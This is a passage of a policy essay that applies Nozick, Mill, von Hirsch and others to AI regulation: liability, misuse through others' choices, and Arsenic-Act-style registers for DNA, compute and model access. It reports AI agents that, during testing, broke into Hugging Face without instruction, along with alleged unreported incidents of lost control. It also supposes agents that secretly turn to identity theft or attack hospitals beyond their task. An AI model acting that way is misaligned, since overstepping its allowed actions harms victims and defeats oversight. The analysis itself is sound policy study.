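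The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick discusses both questions in the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictures rights as a boundary around each person and asks whether others may cross it if they compensate that person. He says no, partly because of the fear this would cause. If anyone could break your arm as long as they compensated you, you would be afraid even if nobody ever did it, and no attacker would owe you anything for the fear. He sees three options for conduct that only might cross a boundary. Society could prohibit it, allow it if those actually injured are compensated, or allow it if everyone exposed to the risk is compensated.

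Nozick finds no easy way to say how small a probability of harm must be for imposing it to violate no one's rights. He suggests that the cut-off might be lower for more severe harms, which matches Feinberg's first rule even though Nozick rejects adding up welfare across people. He also thinks that people who are forbidden an ordinary and important activity because they are unusually dangerous at it, such as an epileptic barred from driving, deserve compensation for the disadvantage. He does not extend this to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on others, or to a manufacturer forbidden to use an unusual and dangerous process. A frontier developer looks much more like the manufacturer than the epileptic, so on Nozick's view the public probably would not owe it compensation for a justified prohibition.

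Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a version of Nozick's third option, which he calls "apocalypse insurance". Ordinary liability insurance lets people take risks they could not cover alone. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of doing damage worth ten times what they own, each can put a tenth of their wealth into a common fund, which would cover the one accident expected on average. Such insurance would be very cheap for a company that might kill everyone, because the insurer would never have to pay. Soares therefore wants the developer to pay everyone at risk in advance, as the price of being allowed to endanger them. He regards endangering people without paying them as a kind of theft, and thinks even a strict libertarian should object to it.

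If everyone accepted $1,000 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, a low price by the standards of rich countries, the payments would total $8.2 trillion. Some people would refuse at any price, and each of them would have a veto, which makes universal consent unworkable. A government could set the price, but the payment would then be a tax on risk, and those who refused would still be in danger. Soares does not think the world could run such a scheme, and he advocates a shutdown enforced by states instead.

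Some libertarians would reject his premise. Murray Rothbard, in *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), allows force only against a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct", and warns that acting on vague and future threats would excuse every kind of tyranny. Extinction through loss of control is a vague and future threat, so it would fail his test. Rothbard's worry about tyranny deserves to be taken seriously, but his test is a poor guide to risk because it ignores the size of the possible harm. It would also forbid penalising Mill's policeman for being drunk on a quiet shift. Mill's own test is wider, though even Rothbard's would allow force against an AI agent that is already breaking into another company's computers.

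The remaining option is to let developers proceed and make them pay for any harm that results. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, defends strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. He thinks this suits AI better than rules made in advance, because legislators do not have to agree on how large the risk is. A company that considers its model safe will expect to pay little. He also prefers it to negligence law because courts deciding negligence ask narrow questions. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects them to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built such a system.

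This argument works well for harms like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim exists and can sue a defendant with plenty of money. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill for cases in which an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. In one of his examples, somebody tells a system to start a profitable business, and it secretly turns to stealing identities. The developer would pay if neither the user nor anyone who modified the system could have foreseen this.

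Liability deters less as the potential harm grows beyond a company's assets, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $1 billion, so a $2 billion precaution that eliminated the risk would be worth its cost to society but not to the shareholders. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of what insurers could pay. Courts could also award extra damages after small accidents that might easily have been large ones, but this would help only if such accidents happened before a disaster.

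Money also cannot compensate the dead as it does other victims. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* cites a traditional rule that money is an adequate remedy only if it can replace the specific thing that was lost. Damages can replace a stolen car or pay a widow's rent, but they cannot compensate her dead husband. Weil's claim that liability adjusts itself to the true size of a risk depends on injured people bringing cases, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue, no court and no company. The managers have a strong reason to be careful because they would die too, but they have decided to go ahead anyway. Anything the law does to change their minds has to happen beforehand, whether it is a fee, a condition on training or an order to stop.

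## When the harm runs through other people's choices

When someone uses an AI model to help build a weapon, it is the user, not the developer, who asks the questions, buys the materials and decides to kill people. Philosophers call a harm remote if conduct leads to it only through some later event, usually another person's free choice. Many think such a choice weakens the case for restraining whoever made the harm possible. If they are right, a developer has a defence against rules aimed at misuse, however likely or terrible the misuse would be.

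### Why another person's choice might matter

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known statement of this view. They wrote that a "free, deliberate and informed intervention" by a second person, who intends the harm or recklessly risks it, normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward 2016) compares the second person to a resistor in an electrical circuit, which weakens whatever passes through it. Many people share this intuition, but its basis is unclear. The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish described it as part of an "ingrained view of the world" but admitted that its origin was "a bit mysterious".

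Part of the explanation may be that a harm is less likely if it depends on someone else's decision. If leaving a car unlocked creates a 10% chance that a thief will take it, and the thief has a 50% chance of hitting somebody, the owner has created only a 5% risk of injury. But this matters much less when one decision affects many people. Suppose a company has 100 million customers and one in ten million would use its model to attempt mass murder. Each customer is almost certainly harmless, but the company should expect about ten attempts.

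A second explanation concerns fairness. Andrew Cornford observes in *Indirect Crimes* that if the law holds people liable for contributing to other people's wrongs, their freedom to do valuable things can depend on whether others behave well. A chemist who loses access to a useful AI model because a stranger might use it to make nerve gas has a real complaint, even if the restriction is justified.

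Neither explanation shows that the person who made the harm possible did nothing wrong. Bazargan-Forward imagines a construction worker who leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal who takes it for a joyride and wrecks some property. In a second version, the worker forgets to set the parking brake and a gale pushes the bulldozer into the property. Bazargan-Forward argues that the vandal, unlike the gale, wrongs the worker as well as the owners, because he uses the worker's mistake for a purpose the worker rejects. This makes the vandal's conduct worse but does not reduce the worker's fault, and the worker may still have to pay for the damage. A criminal who misuses a model may similarly wrong its developer, but the developer still had reason to take precautions against misuse.

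### Fair imputation

The criminal law theorist Andreas von Hirsch did much of the work on when the law may punish people for remote harms. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, set out his three classes:

- **Abstract endangerment.** The law bans a type of conduct that is usually dangerous, and so catches some people who endanger nobody, such as a driver who is over the alcohol limit but knows from tests that the amount does not impair her.
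- **Intervening choices.** Someone leaves a gun and ammunition in a car, and a thief may take them and shoot somebody.
- **Accumulative harm.** One household's rubbish does a river no noticeable damage, but the rubbish of a whole town makes people ill.

An AI law may raise all three problems. California's threshold of 10^26 training operations will probably cover some models that are safe. Misuse depends on choices other people make after a model is built, and several companies may each add a little to a danger that none of them would create alone.

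Von Hirsch and Andrew Simester, in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), think it is not enough to weigh the gravity and probability of a remote harm against the value of the conduct, because liberty would then be just one more factor with no fixed weight. They add that it must be fair to impute the harm, meaning to hold the first person answerable for what the second one chose. Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, explains that they look for "normative involvement" in the later choice. Advocating a crime counts, and so does advising someone on how to commit it. Supplying a product counts if its core function is to do harm, so a dealer who sells a military flamethrower is involved in the crime the buyer commits with it, while a dealer who sells a car later used in a robbery is not. In borderline cases they would also require the supplier to intend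 a criminal use.

Baker proposes similar limits in *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*. He argues against the "broken windows" case for punishing beggars, which holds that begging signals to criminals that nobody polices the area. He says beggars are not involved in the crimes that follow, because they neither knowingly assist nor intentionally encourage them. He also counts "underwriting" another person's crime as involvement. He would allow the punishment of uninvolved people only where necessary to prevent extraordinarily grave harm.

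A general-purpose model is much more like the car than the flamethrower. Someone who trained a model to write ransomware and advertised it to criminals would be normatively involved in their attacks. So would a company that kept serving a customer after discovering that he was designing a pathogen, because it would be knowingly assisting him. But under these tests a legislature could rarely criminalize merely releasing a general-purpose model that somebody might misuse. Baker's exception could apply to mass death, provided that no lesser measure would prevent it.

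Ferzan thinks the tests are too narrow. Advocacy, advice or supplying a flamethrower may be enough to make someone answerable for another person's crime, but she sees no argument that only these are enough. She quotes the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who denies that anyone has a moral privilege to send a jogger across Central Park at night for cigarettes. An attacker's free choice would not excuse whoever sent the jogger into obvious danger for something so trivial. Ferzan would ask whether someone took an unjustified risk, counting other people's predictable crimes among the dangers. She admits that this only moves the problem, since one still has to decide which risks are unjustified. But it does at least rightly make a developer's excuse depend on its reason for taking the risk. A company that releases a dangerous model for a trivial gain has a much weaker excuse than one that releases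 the same model to speed up medical research.

### Regulation before blame

Duff and Marshall avoid much of this difficulty by separating two principles that they think most writers, including Mill, conflate. The Harmful Conduct Principle gives the state a reason to criminalise conduct that wrongfully causes or risks harm. The Harm Prevention Principle gives it a reason to regulate conduct whenever doing so would efficiently prevent harm, even if the conduct itself is not dangerous.

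Duff and Marshall return to the example of the gun in the car. A law requiring people to take reasonable care not to help criminals would leave gun owners unsure what to do, so a prudent legislature writes definite rules about licences and storage. Some owners will break these rules without endangering anyone. The Harmful Conduct Principle cannot justify punishing them, but Duff and Marshall think the state can justify it in two stages. It first makes a rule to prevent harm, which must work without burdening people unreasonably. Once the rule exists, citizens ought to obey it, so breaking it is a wrong that the state may have reason to punish.

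An AI law could likewise require developers to test whether their models help beginners make weapons, and fine a company that skips the test. The fine would be for skipping the test, so no court would have to decide whether the company is to blame for a murder that nobody has committed. The objection about fair imputation therefore largely disappears.

Ferzan would still object to punishing someone who broke such a rule knowing it was safe. She doubts that a man who runs a red light at noon, with nobody in sight for miles, has done anything wrong. Duff and Marshall consider letting expert drivers earn exemptions by passing a harder test, but point out that this is another regulation, with its own burdens. Exemptions for AI would have the same problem. A small model for predicting the weather might deserve one, but someone would have to check what it could do. For a frontier model, that check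 would resemble the test the developer wanted to avoid.

### Whether Mill requires the restrained person to cause the harm

It is less clear that Mill would accept the Harm Prevention Principle. D. G. Brown proposed the harm-causation reading in 1972, and David Lyons answered in 1979 with the harm-prevention reading, on which society may restrain even people who cause no harm in order to prevent harm. Lyons's best evidence is that Mill would compel people to testify in court and to perform easy rescues. Many philosophers would say that someone who walks past a drowning child only allows the death and does not cause it, although Mill himself says that people can cause evil by inaction.

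Mark Tunick (2024) revived a strict form of the harm-causation reading, as Saunders explains in his reply, *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*. Tunick thinks society may restrain only the proximate cause of a harm, which usually means the last person who freely chose to bring it about. He relies on Mill's evidence to an 1870 Royal Commission about the Contagious Diseases Acts, which tried to limit sexually transmitted disease by restricting prostitutes. Mill objected that the men, not the women, carried infection home to their innocent wives. If preventing harm were enough to justify interference, Tunick argues, Mill should have had no objection in principle to restricting the women.

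Saunders answers that Mill objected to singling the women out. Mill told the commission that if the state examined anybody, it should examine "men as well as women", and he later said much the same. If he had believed that the state could interfere only with the proximate cause of harm, he should have ruled out examining the women at all. Saunders also finds practical reasons for Mill's preference, since Mill thought the examinations more degrading for women than for men and worried that they would look like official approval of prostitution.

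Other passages also count against Tunick. Mill would allow punishing someone who instigates an assassination if an overt act follows and has a "probable connexion" with the instigation, even though the assassin made the final choice. Mill has special rules for speech, however, so this example does not justify punishing every kind of conduct that leads others to do harm. In an 1868 letter he called for a greater effort against people who receive stolen goods, because without them there could be "no professional or habitual thieves". He would also punish the drunk policeman, even though other people commit the crimes that the policeman fails to stop.

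Tunick could reply that the policeman directly harms the public by denying it protection it had a right to expect. He could likewise say that a receiver of stolen goods directly harms the owner by keeping his property from him. But Mill's stated reason for pursuing receivers was that they sustain a class of thieves, and that reason concerns future thefts by other people.

Saunders is right that Mill did not limit interference to proximate causes, but he does not claim to have proved Lyons's reading. In 1988 Samuel LaSelva suggested an intermediate reading, on which it is enough for a person to be "part of the sequence of events that results in harm". This reading fits the instigator and the receiver. Neither is much like an AI developer, because the receiver usually knows what he is buying and the instigator wants the crime to happen. The policeman is a closer match, since he intends no crime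 and cannot say who will commit one, but he has taken on a duty to prevent crime. Mill's examples show that another person's choice does not automatically protect a contributor, but they leave open how much a merely careless contributor has to answer for.

The three readings have different consequences for a developer whose model a criminal might misuse. On Tunick's reading, the harm principle lets the state act against the criminal but protects the developer, unless the user was not responsible for his actions. This protection would mainly help people who give models away, because Mill does not count selling as part of individual liberty. On LaSelva's reading, the state may restrain the developer as well as the criminal. Lyons's reading also allows it to restrain a careful company whose own model is harmless, for example by ordering it to slow down because its progress spurs on a reckless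 rival. Such an order would still have to promote the general welfare. A regulator who only wants to reduce misuse does not need a principle as broad as Lyons's.

### How much the model adds

LaSelva's test is too loose to use alone, since the firm that supplies a criminal's electricity is also part of the sequence. Legislators have therefore tried to say how large a contribution must be. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the developer's conduct would "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. Its treatment of intervening people varies with the type of harm. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, although a person has to build and release the weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which seems to exclude an attack that a hacker directs at every step.

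New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's definition. The version the legislature first passed, in 2025, was more explicit about harm caused by an intervening person. It attributed that harm to a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable design, security or safety measures could have prevented it. Whatever their legal status, these conditions are a useful moral test, though each is harder to apply to AI than it seems.

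Whether misuse is foreseeable depends on whether one considers a single sale or all of them. No single sale makes mass murder probable, but ten attempts among 100 million customers are foreseeable. The company decides to release the model to everybody at once, so it is fairer to judge all the sales together.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, argues that critics of openly published models should measure marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond that of existing technology such as web search. It asks researchers to describe the threat, estimate the existing risk and the defences against it, gather evidence of what the model adds, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. Most of the misuse studies it examines skipped some of these steps.

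Suppose a determined amateur has a 2% chance of making a deadly toxin with textbooks and the internet, and a 3% chance with a model's help. The model has added one percentage point, however alarming its answers are. That small increase can still matter. If ten such amateurs try and each success would kill 100,000 people, the model's help adds 10,000 expected deaths.

Evidence of marginal risk also goes out of date quickly. In a RAND study published in January 2024, teams that planned a biological attack with a language model did not produce plans that were significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that, on a similar planning task, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Researchers graded only written plans in both experiments, so the results do not show whether anyone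 could have carried one out. But a developer that used the RAND result to defend a later model would have been relying on evidence about a different model.

It is harder to decide whether the baseline should include rivals' models. If it does, ten equally dangerous models could each have a marginal risk close to zero, even if together they accounted for nearly all of the danger. California's statute avoids this result by excluding information only if the public can already get it in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class to which these systems belong. A company can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's model, to show that information was already available. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework was more permissive, allowing the company under certain conditions to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable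 ones.

The condition about safeguards is easiest to defend when a precaution takes little effort. A company that could block an obvious request for help with nerve agents, and does not bother, has made a free choice of its own. It has a much better excuse if a skilled attacker spends months defeating good safeguards. The condition gives the wrong result when no safeguard would work, because the developer of the least controllable model could then claim that nothing would have prevented the harm. Keeping the model to itself would have prevented it, and a developer that has no way to make a model's release safe should not release it.

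### When nobody chose the harm

All these arguments assume that a responsible person comes between the developer and the victim. In July 2026, there was no such person when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because no user or employee had instructed them to attack it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state, in a news conference and complaint, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (AFP, 2026).

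The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. California wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each one. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count them differently. More importantly, the state wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which would be preventive restraint based on a harm that has already happened.

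OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Xinhua adds that the company is isolating its tests better and restricting their internet access.

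The point about other laboratories could help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to call the attack unforeseeable. OpenAI may have a stronger argument about scale, since Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. A court would need more evidence than this one break-in to accept Bonta's claim that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure. The alleged record of 80 incidents might provide that evidence, if the state can prove the number and show that the incidents were serious.

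Whatever the court decides about care and scale, OpenAI cannot shift responsibility to an intervening person. Duff and Marshall note that someone who leaves out a gun cannot so readily pass the blame to a young child who picks it up, because the child is not a responsible agent. The Hugging Face agents are like the child, since no court can fine them and they owe nobody compensation. OpenAI trained them, equipped them and set the test, so it remains responsible even if they chose the attack and recognised that it was outside their task. If their ability to choose excused the company, developers could reduce their responsibility by building systems that were harder to control.

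So even Tunick's strict reading permits restraint here, because OpenAI is the last responsible party before the harm. The same reasoning applies to some of the harm in some misuse cases. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to rob one bank, and the agent breaks into forty hospitals to use their computers. The criminal's choice comes between the developer and the bank robbery, but he never chose to attack the hospitals. As companies sell agents that make more decisions on their own, they will less often be able to say that someone else chose the harm.

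## The sale of poisons as a model for regulating dangerous AI inputs

Someone who wants to use AI to build a weapon usually needs to buy access to a capable model, and perhaps a lot of computing time to train or adapt one. For a biological weapon, he may also need synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. A government could try to stop him at the point of sale, but nearly all other buyers are honest. Mill addresses the same difficulty with the sale of poisons in the last chapter of *On Liberty*.

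### What Mill would allow

The simplest measure is a ban. Mill thinks the state could rightly prohibit the manufacture and sale of poisons if nobody ever used them "for any purpose except the commission of murder". But people also want poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would stop them too. A general-purpose AI model also has many honest users, so it would not meet Mill's condition for a ban.

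Mill accepts warning labels on dangerous drugs, since no buyer could want to be ignorant of the danger. A law requiring developers to tell customers what their models can do and how they fail is just as easy to justify. Labels help prevent accidents, but they don't stop a murderer, who wants a drug that is poisonous. A very detailed warning about a model's ability to design toxins might even help him choose that model.

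Mill rejects a rule that would require a doctor's certificate "in all cases", because it would make buying poison for legitimate uses "sometimes impossible, always expensive". A farmer who wanted to poison the rats in his barn would have to pay a doctor with no expertise in pest control, and could not buy the poison at all if there were no doctor nearby.

Mill instead recommends "preappointed evidence", Bentham's term for a record that the law requires in advance so that people can trace a later wrong. Mill compares it to the formalities, such as signing before witnesses, that the law requires before it will enforce a contract. These make it harder to invent a contract or hide a defect in one. For poisons, the law could require the seller to register the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the quality and quantity sold, and to ask what the buyer wanted the poison for and record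 the answer. If the buyer had no prescription, the law could also require a third person to be present. Mill thinks such rules would generally be "no material impediment" to buying poison, but a considerable one to misusing it undetected.

A register of this kind lets almost everyone buy. A man who intends to poison his wife can say that he has rats, and the druggist will record that reason and sell him the arsenic. But he may hold back because he knows that, if she dies, the police will find his name, the date and the quantity in the druggist's book.

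Mill allows more control over people who sell alcohol, at least where customers drink on the premises, because offences are especially likely to begin there. The state may confine this trade to people of "known or vouched-for respectability", regulate opening hours, and withdraw a licence if the landlord repeatedly allows breaches of the peace or criminals use the house to plan offences. But he would not let the state reduce the number of public houses just to make drink harder to get. That would inconvenience everyone because some people would abuse easy access, and it would treat working people as children.

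### The Arsenic Act

When Mill published this advice in 1859, most of it had been law for eight years. *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"* (Bartrip, 1992) describes how the law came about. Arsenic had no colour, smell or taste, and a small dose could kill. It was also cheap and useful. Farmers dipped sheep in it, manufacturers coloured wallpaper and toys with it, and doctors prescribed it for skin diseases. Grocers sold it alongside food. Coroners in England and Wales recorded 540 deaths by poisoning in 1837 and 1838, 185 of them involving arsenic. Accidents were probably the main danger, but the campaign for a law concentrated on murder.

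Parliament did the same in the *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851*, whose preamble gives only one reason for the law, that unrestricted sale "facilitates the Commission of Crime". The Earl of Carlisle, who introduced the bill in the House of Lords, declined to describe recent poisonings because he thought the subject fascinated "a certain class of minds".

The *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851* required the seller to record the quantity, the date, the stated purpose, and the buyer's name, address and occupation before handing over any arsenic. Both signed the entry, unless the buyer could not write. A stranger could buy only in front of a witness who knew both him and the seller, and nobody under full age could buy at all. A seller who broke these rules, a buyer who lied or a witness who vouched for someone he did not know faced a penalty of up to £20. The Act exempted medical prescriptions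 and wholesale orders from retailers. Mill's version is stricter in one respect, since he would allow the law to demand a witness whenever there was no prescription, even if the druggist knew the customer.

The idea was older than either of them, since the Irish *Apothecaries' Hall Act, 1791* required a signed register for sales of less than a pound.

The 1851 Act also required sellers to mix each pound of arsenic with at least an ounce of soot or half an ounce of indigo, a measure that Mill never discusses. The mixture would visibly discolour food such as porridge. Buyers who said that colouring would make the arsenic unfit for their purpose could buy it uncoloured, but only in quantities of ten pounds or more. Mill calls preappointed evidence the only method "apparent to me" of obstructing poisoners without a significant loss of liberty. Colouring seems to be another, since rats would presumably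 still eat the coloured arsenic, and it makes the crime harder to commit as well as easier to trace.

### Mill's letter to the Home Secretary

On 5 May 1851, while Parliament was considering the bill, Mill wrote to the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, about a clause that would have prevented anyone "other than a male person of full age" from buying less than ten pounds of arsenic. In the letter, printed in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XIV*, he called the clause a "gross insult to every woman in the country". He pointed out that men outnumbered women in the criminal records by four to one. He wrote that Parliament was reacting to two or three recent poisonings by women, and that it might as well have restricted red-haired men if the last few murderers had been red-haired men.

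The final Act lets women buy on the same terms as men. It is unclear when the clause disappeared. Mill believed in May that the Lords had added it and that the Commons were about to pass it, but according to Bartrip, the Lords dropped the idea in March after "indignant remonstrances of ladies".

Another passage in the letter makes it harder to cite Mill in favour of registers. He wrote that even if all the bill's restrictions applied equally to both sexes, they would treat everyone except the government and its agents "as children", and would give up part of what was valuable in English freedom. The bill already included the register. Since he wrote of "all the restrictions", he more likely changed his mind during the next eight years. He may instead have been thinking mainly of the ban on small sales, which would have kept rat poison out of every household if it had applied to everyone.

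Mill might have been less confident in 1859 if he had known how badly the Act was working. Alfred Taylor, a leading expert on poisons, said in 1857 that he had never heard of anyone paying a penalty under it, though a druggist in Accrington had been fined £5. A few years later Taylor called the Act "a dead letter", because village shopkeepers were selling uncoloured arsenic to anybody who asked. Bartrip concludes that the Act probably had little effect on poisoning, though nobody kept figures on compliance. Enforcement improved only after an Act of 1868 confined the sale of many poisons to qualified pharmacists, whose professional society then prosecuted unqualified sellers. This suggests a register works best alongside something like Mill's licence for publicans, because a seller who can lose the right to trade has a reason to keep the register properly.

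### Synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA is probably the closest modern equivalent of arsenic. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a page from NIST, the US standards agency, calls it fundamental to American biotechnology but warns that people could misuse it. Biologists order sequences online for ordinary research, and some sequences could be assembled into a dangerous virus. An AI model might supply the expertise an attacker lacks, but the attacker would still need the DNA.

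The American government first published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers of synthetic DNA in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how one executive order made screening a condition of federal funding and another, in 2025, put that condition's future in doubt. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a firmer policy. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

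Certification resembles Mill's licence, and the eight-year record resembles his register. Screening goes further than either, because a supplier compares the order with a list of dangerous sequences and may hold it until the customer explains. For that customer, screening is closer to the medical certificate, which Mill rejected as a requirement "in all cases", but screening delays only a few buyers. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, flag 1% of them, and take up an hour of the customer's time on each flagged order. Honest customers would lose about 10,000 hours. Requiring a certificate for every order would take up a hundred times as much of their time, and nearly all the extra time would be spent on sequences that match nothing dangerous.

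The policy's coverage is harder to defend. A privately funded laboratory, or a person working alone, can still buy from a supplier that checks nothing. The Arsenic Act, by contrast, was stricter with unknown buyers, requiring a witness when a druggist sold to a stranger but not when he sold to a customer he knew. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. Such a law would still have gaps. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports a warning from Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that an attacker could order many short pieces of DNA from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and that the policy does not cover the many benchtop synthesisers already in laboratories.

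By 2026, the European Commission had included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. The British government's 2024 guidance was voluntary. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

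The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting screening, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Most of the work would fall on DNA companies, so the AI companies gave up little by signing. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, but they may have something to gain. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a mandatory rule would give compliant companies a competitive advantage. Doctors and pharmacists similarly supported arsenic controls partly to win business from unqualified rivals. They were still right that arsenic was too easy to buy, so a supporter's self-interest is a reason to examine a rule closely but not to reject it.

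### Computing time and restricted models

Cloud-computing companies rent out the chips that developers use to train models, and a law could make them check who is renting. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, closely resembled Mill's register. A company that rented out enough computing power to train a very large model would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, and keep the records for seven years. The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule the same year that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. By the end of 2025 the department had not finalized the rule, and Britain had no equivalent. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations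 in training.

A check on very large purchases of computing power would inconvenience few people. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's current law, would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Anyone who spends that much already deals with lawyers and accountants and can also state a name and a purpose. But the check would identify developers and miss most criminals, because running a model that someone else has trained takes far less computing power than training one. It would also miss developers that own their chips.

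The objection in Mill's letter also applies to the Commerce Department's proposal, which would have checked foreigners but not Americans. The reason for this distinction is better than the one for singling out women, because American police cannot easily find or arrest someone abroad and may therefore get more information from a record of foreign customers that they could not get otherwise. But an American could train the same model and do the same damage. A rule that applied to every large customer would cover both without suggesting that foreigners are the dangerous ones.

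Anthropic adopted something like the Arsenic Act's colouring rule for access to its models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Most customers lose little by using it, just as most people with rats lost little by using blue arsenic. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research, whose work the safeguards may obstruct, can apply for Mythos.

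A company that chooses its customers coerces nobody, so the harm principle does not forbid Anthropic's arrangement. If a government ordered every company to do the same, it would restrict buyers, and Mill's complaint about certificates would apply to those who wanted the stronger version. The order would be easier to justify than requiring a certificate from every buyer, provided the safeguarded version was good enough for ordinary work and qualified applicants received a prompt answer.

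### Where a register fails

Preappointed evidence works by deterring people who do not want to be caught. Suppose a would-be poisoner thinks he has a 10% chance of conviction without a register and a 60% chance with one. The register makes his expected punishment six times as large, which might well change his mind. But if he plans to die in the attack, or does not care about prison, his expected punishment is zero in both cases. Anyone trying to kill most of humanity would leave no police to check the register if he succeeded, and is likely to be indifferent to punishment anyway.

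Modern DNA screening can stop some determined attackers, because suppliers report suspicious orders before anyone is hurt. Mill allows this, since he lets the authorities stop a crime in preparation. An unexplained order for part of the smallpox genome would at least justify asking some questions. A druggist's record of sales could not prevent a poisoning if nobody read it until after the victim had died, so the case for DNA screening against determined attackers rests more on checking orders than on recording them.

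Accidents need different measures. In 1858 a druggist's assistant in Bradford sold a confectioner arsenic, mistaking it for plaster of Paris. About 200 people fell ill from peppermints made with it, and 20 died. The assistant did not know he was selling arsenic, so a register of sales would have been useless, although a label on the cask might have prevented the poisonings. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, there was no customer to record. Rules about storage and the isolation of tests are more useful for such accidents than records of sales.

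Registering buyers also works less well for model weights because they can be copied. A poisoner who uses up his arsenic has to buy more, and each purchase is recorded, whereas someone with a model's weights can keep using and sharing them without returning to the developer. If a developer gave the weights to 50 carefully checked organisations and one let them leak, thousands of people who were not on the register could have the model. A company that publishes its weights for anyone to download cannot keep a useful list of who has them. Vetted access is therefore suited to models that stay on the company's own computers.

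### Privacy and honest buyers

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can also keep a much more revealing register than Mill's druggist could. The druggist learned that a customer had bought two ounces of arsenic and claimed to have rats. A company that stores everything its customers type may learn about their illnesses, marriages and unfinished ideas. Mill would probably have found this hard to accept, since he valued freedom of thought at least as much as the freedom to buy poisons. A company could reduce the intrusion by recording every customer's identity but storing conversations only when an automatic check finds signs of serious misuse. It would sometimes lose evidence that would have helped the police, but this seems reasonable when nearly all the conversations are innocent.

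DNA orders raise a similar problem, because a list of the sequences a company buys may reveal which drug it is developing. If suppliers keep separate records, each knows only about its own orders, but an attacker can split an order among several of them unnoticed. Suppliers would catch more of these orders with a shared record, and that record would be worth much more to a thief. As a compromise, they could share only orders that resemble part of a dangerous sequence, though very short pieces can also resemble harmless sequences.

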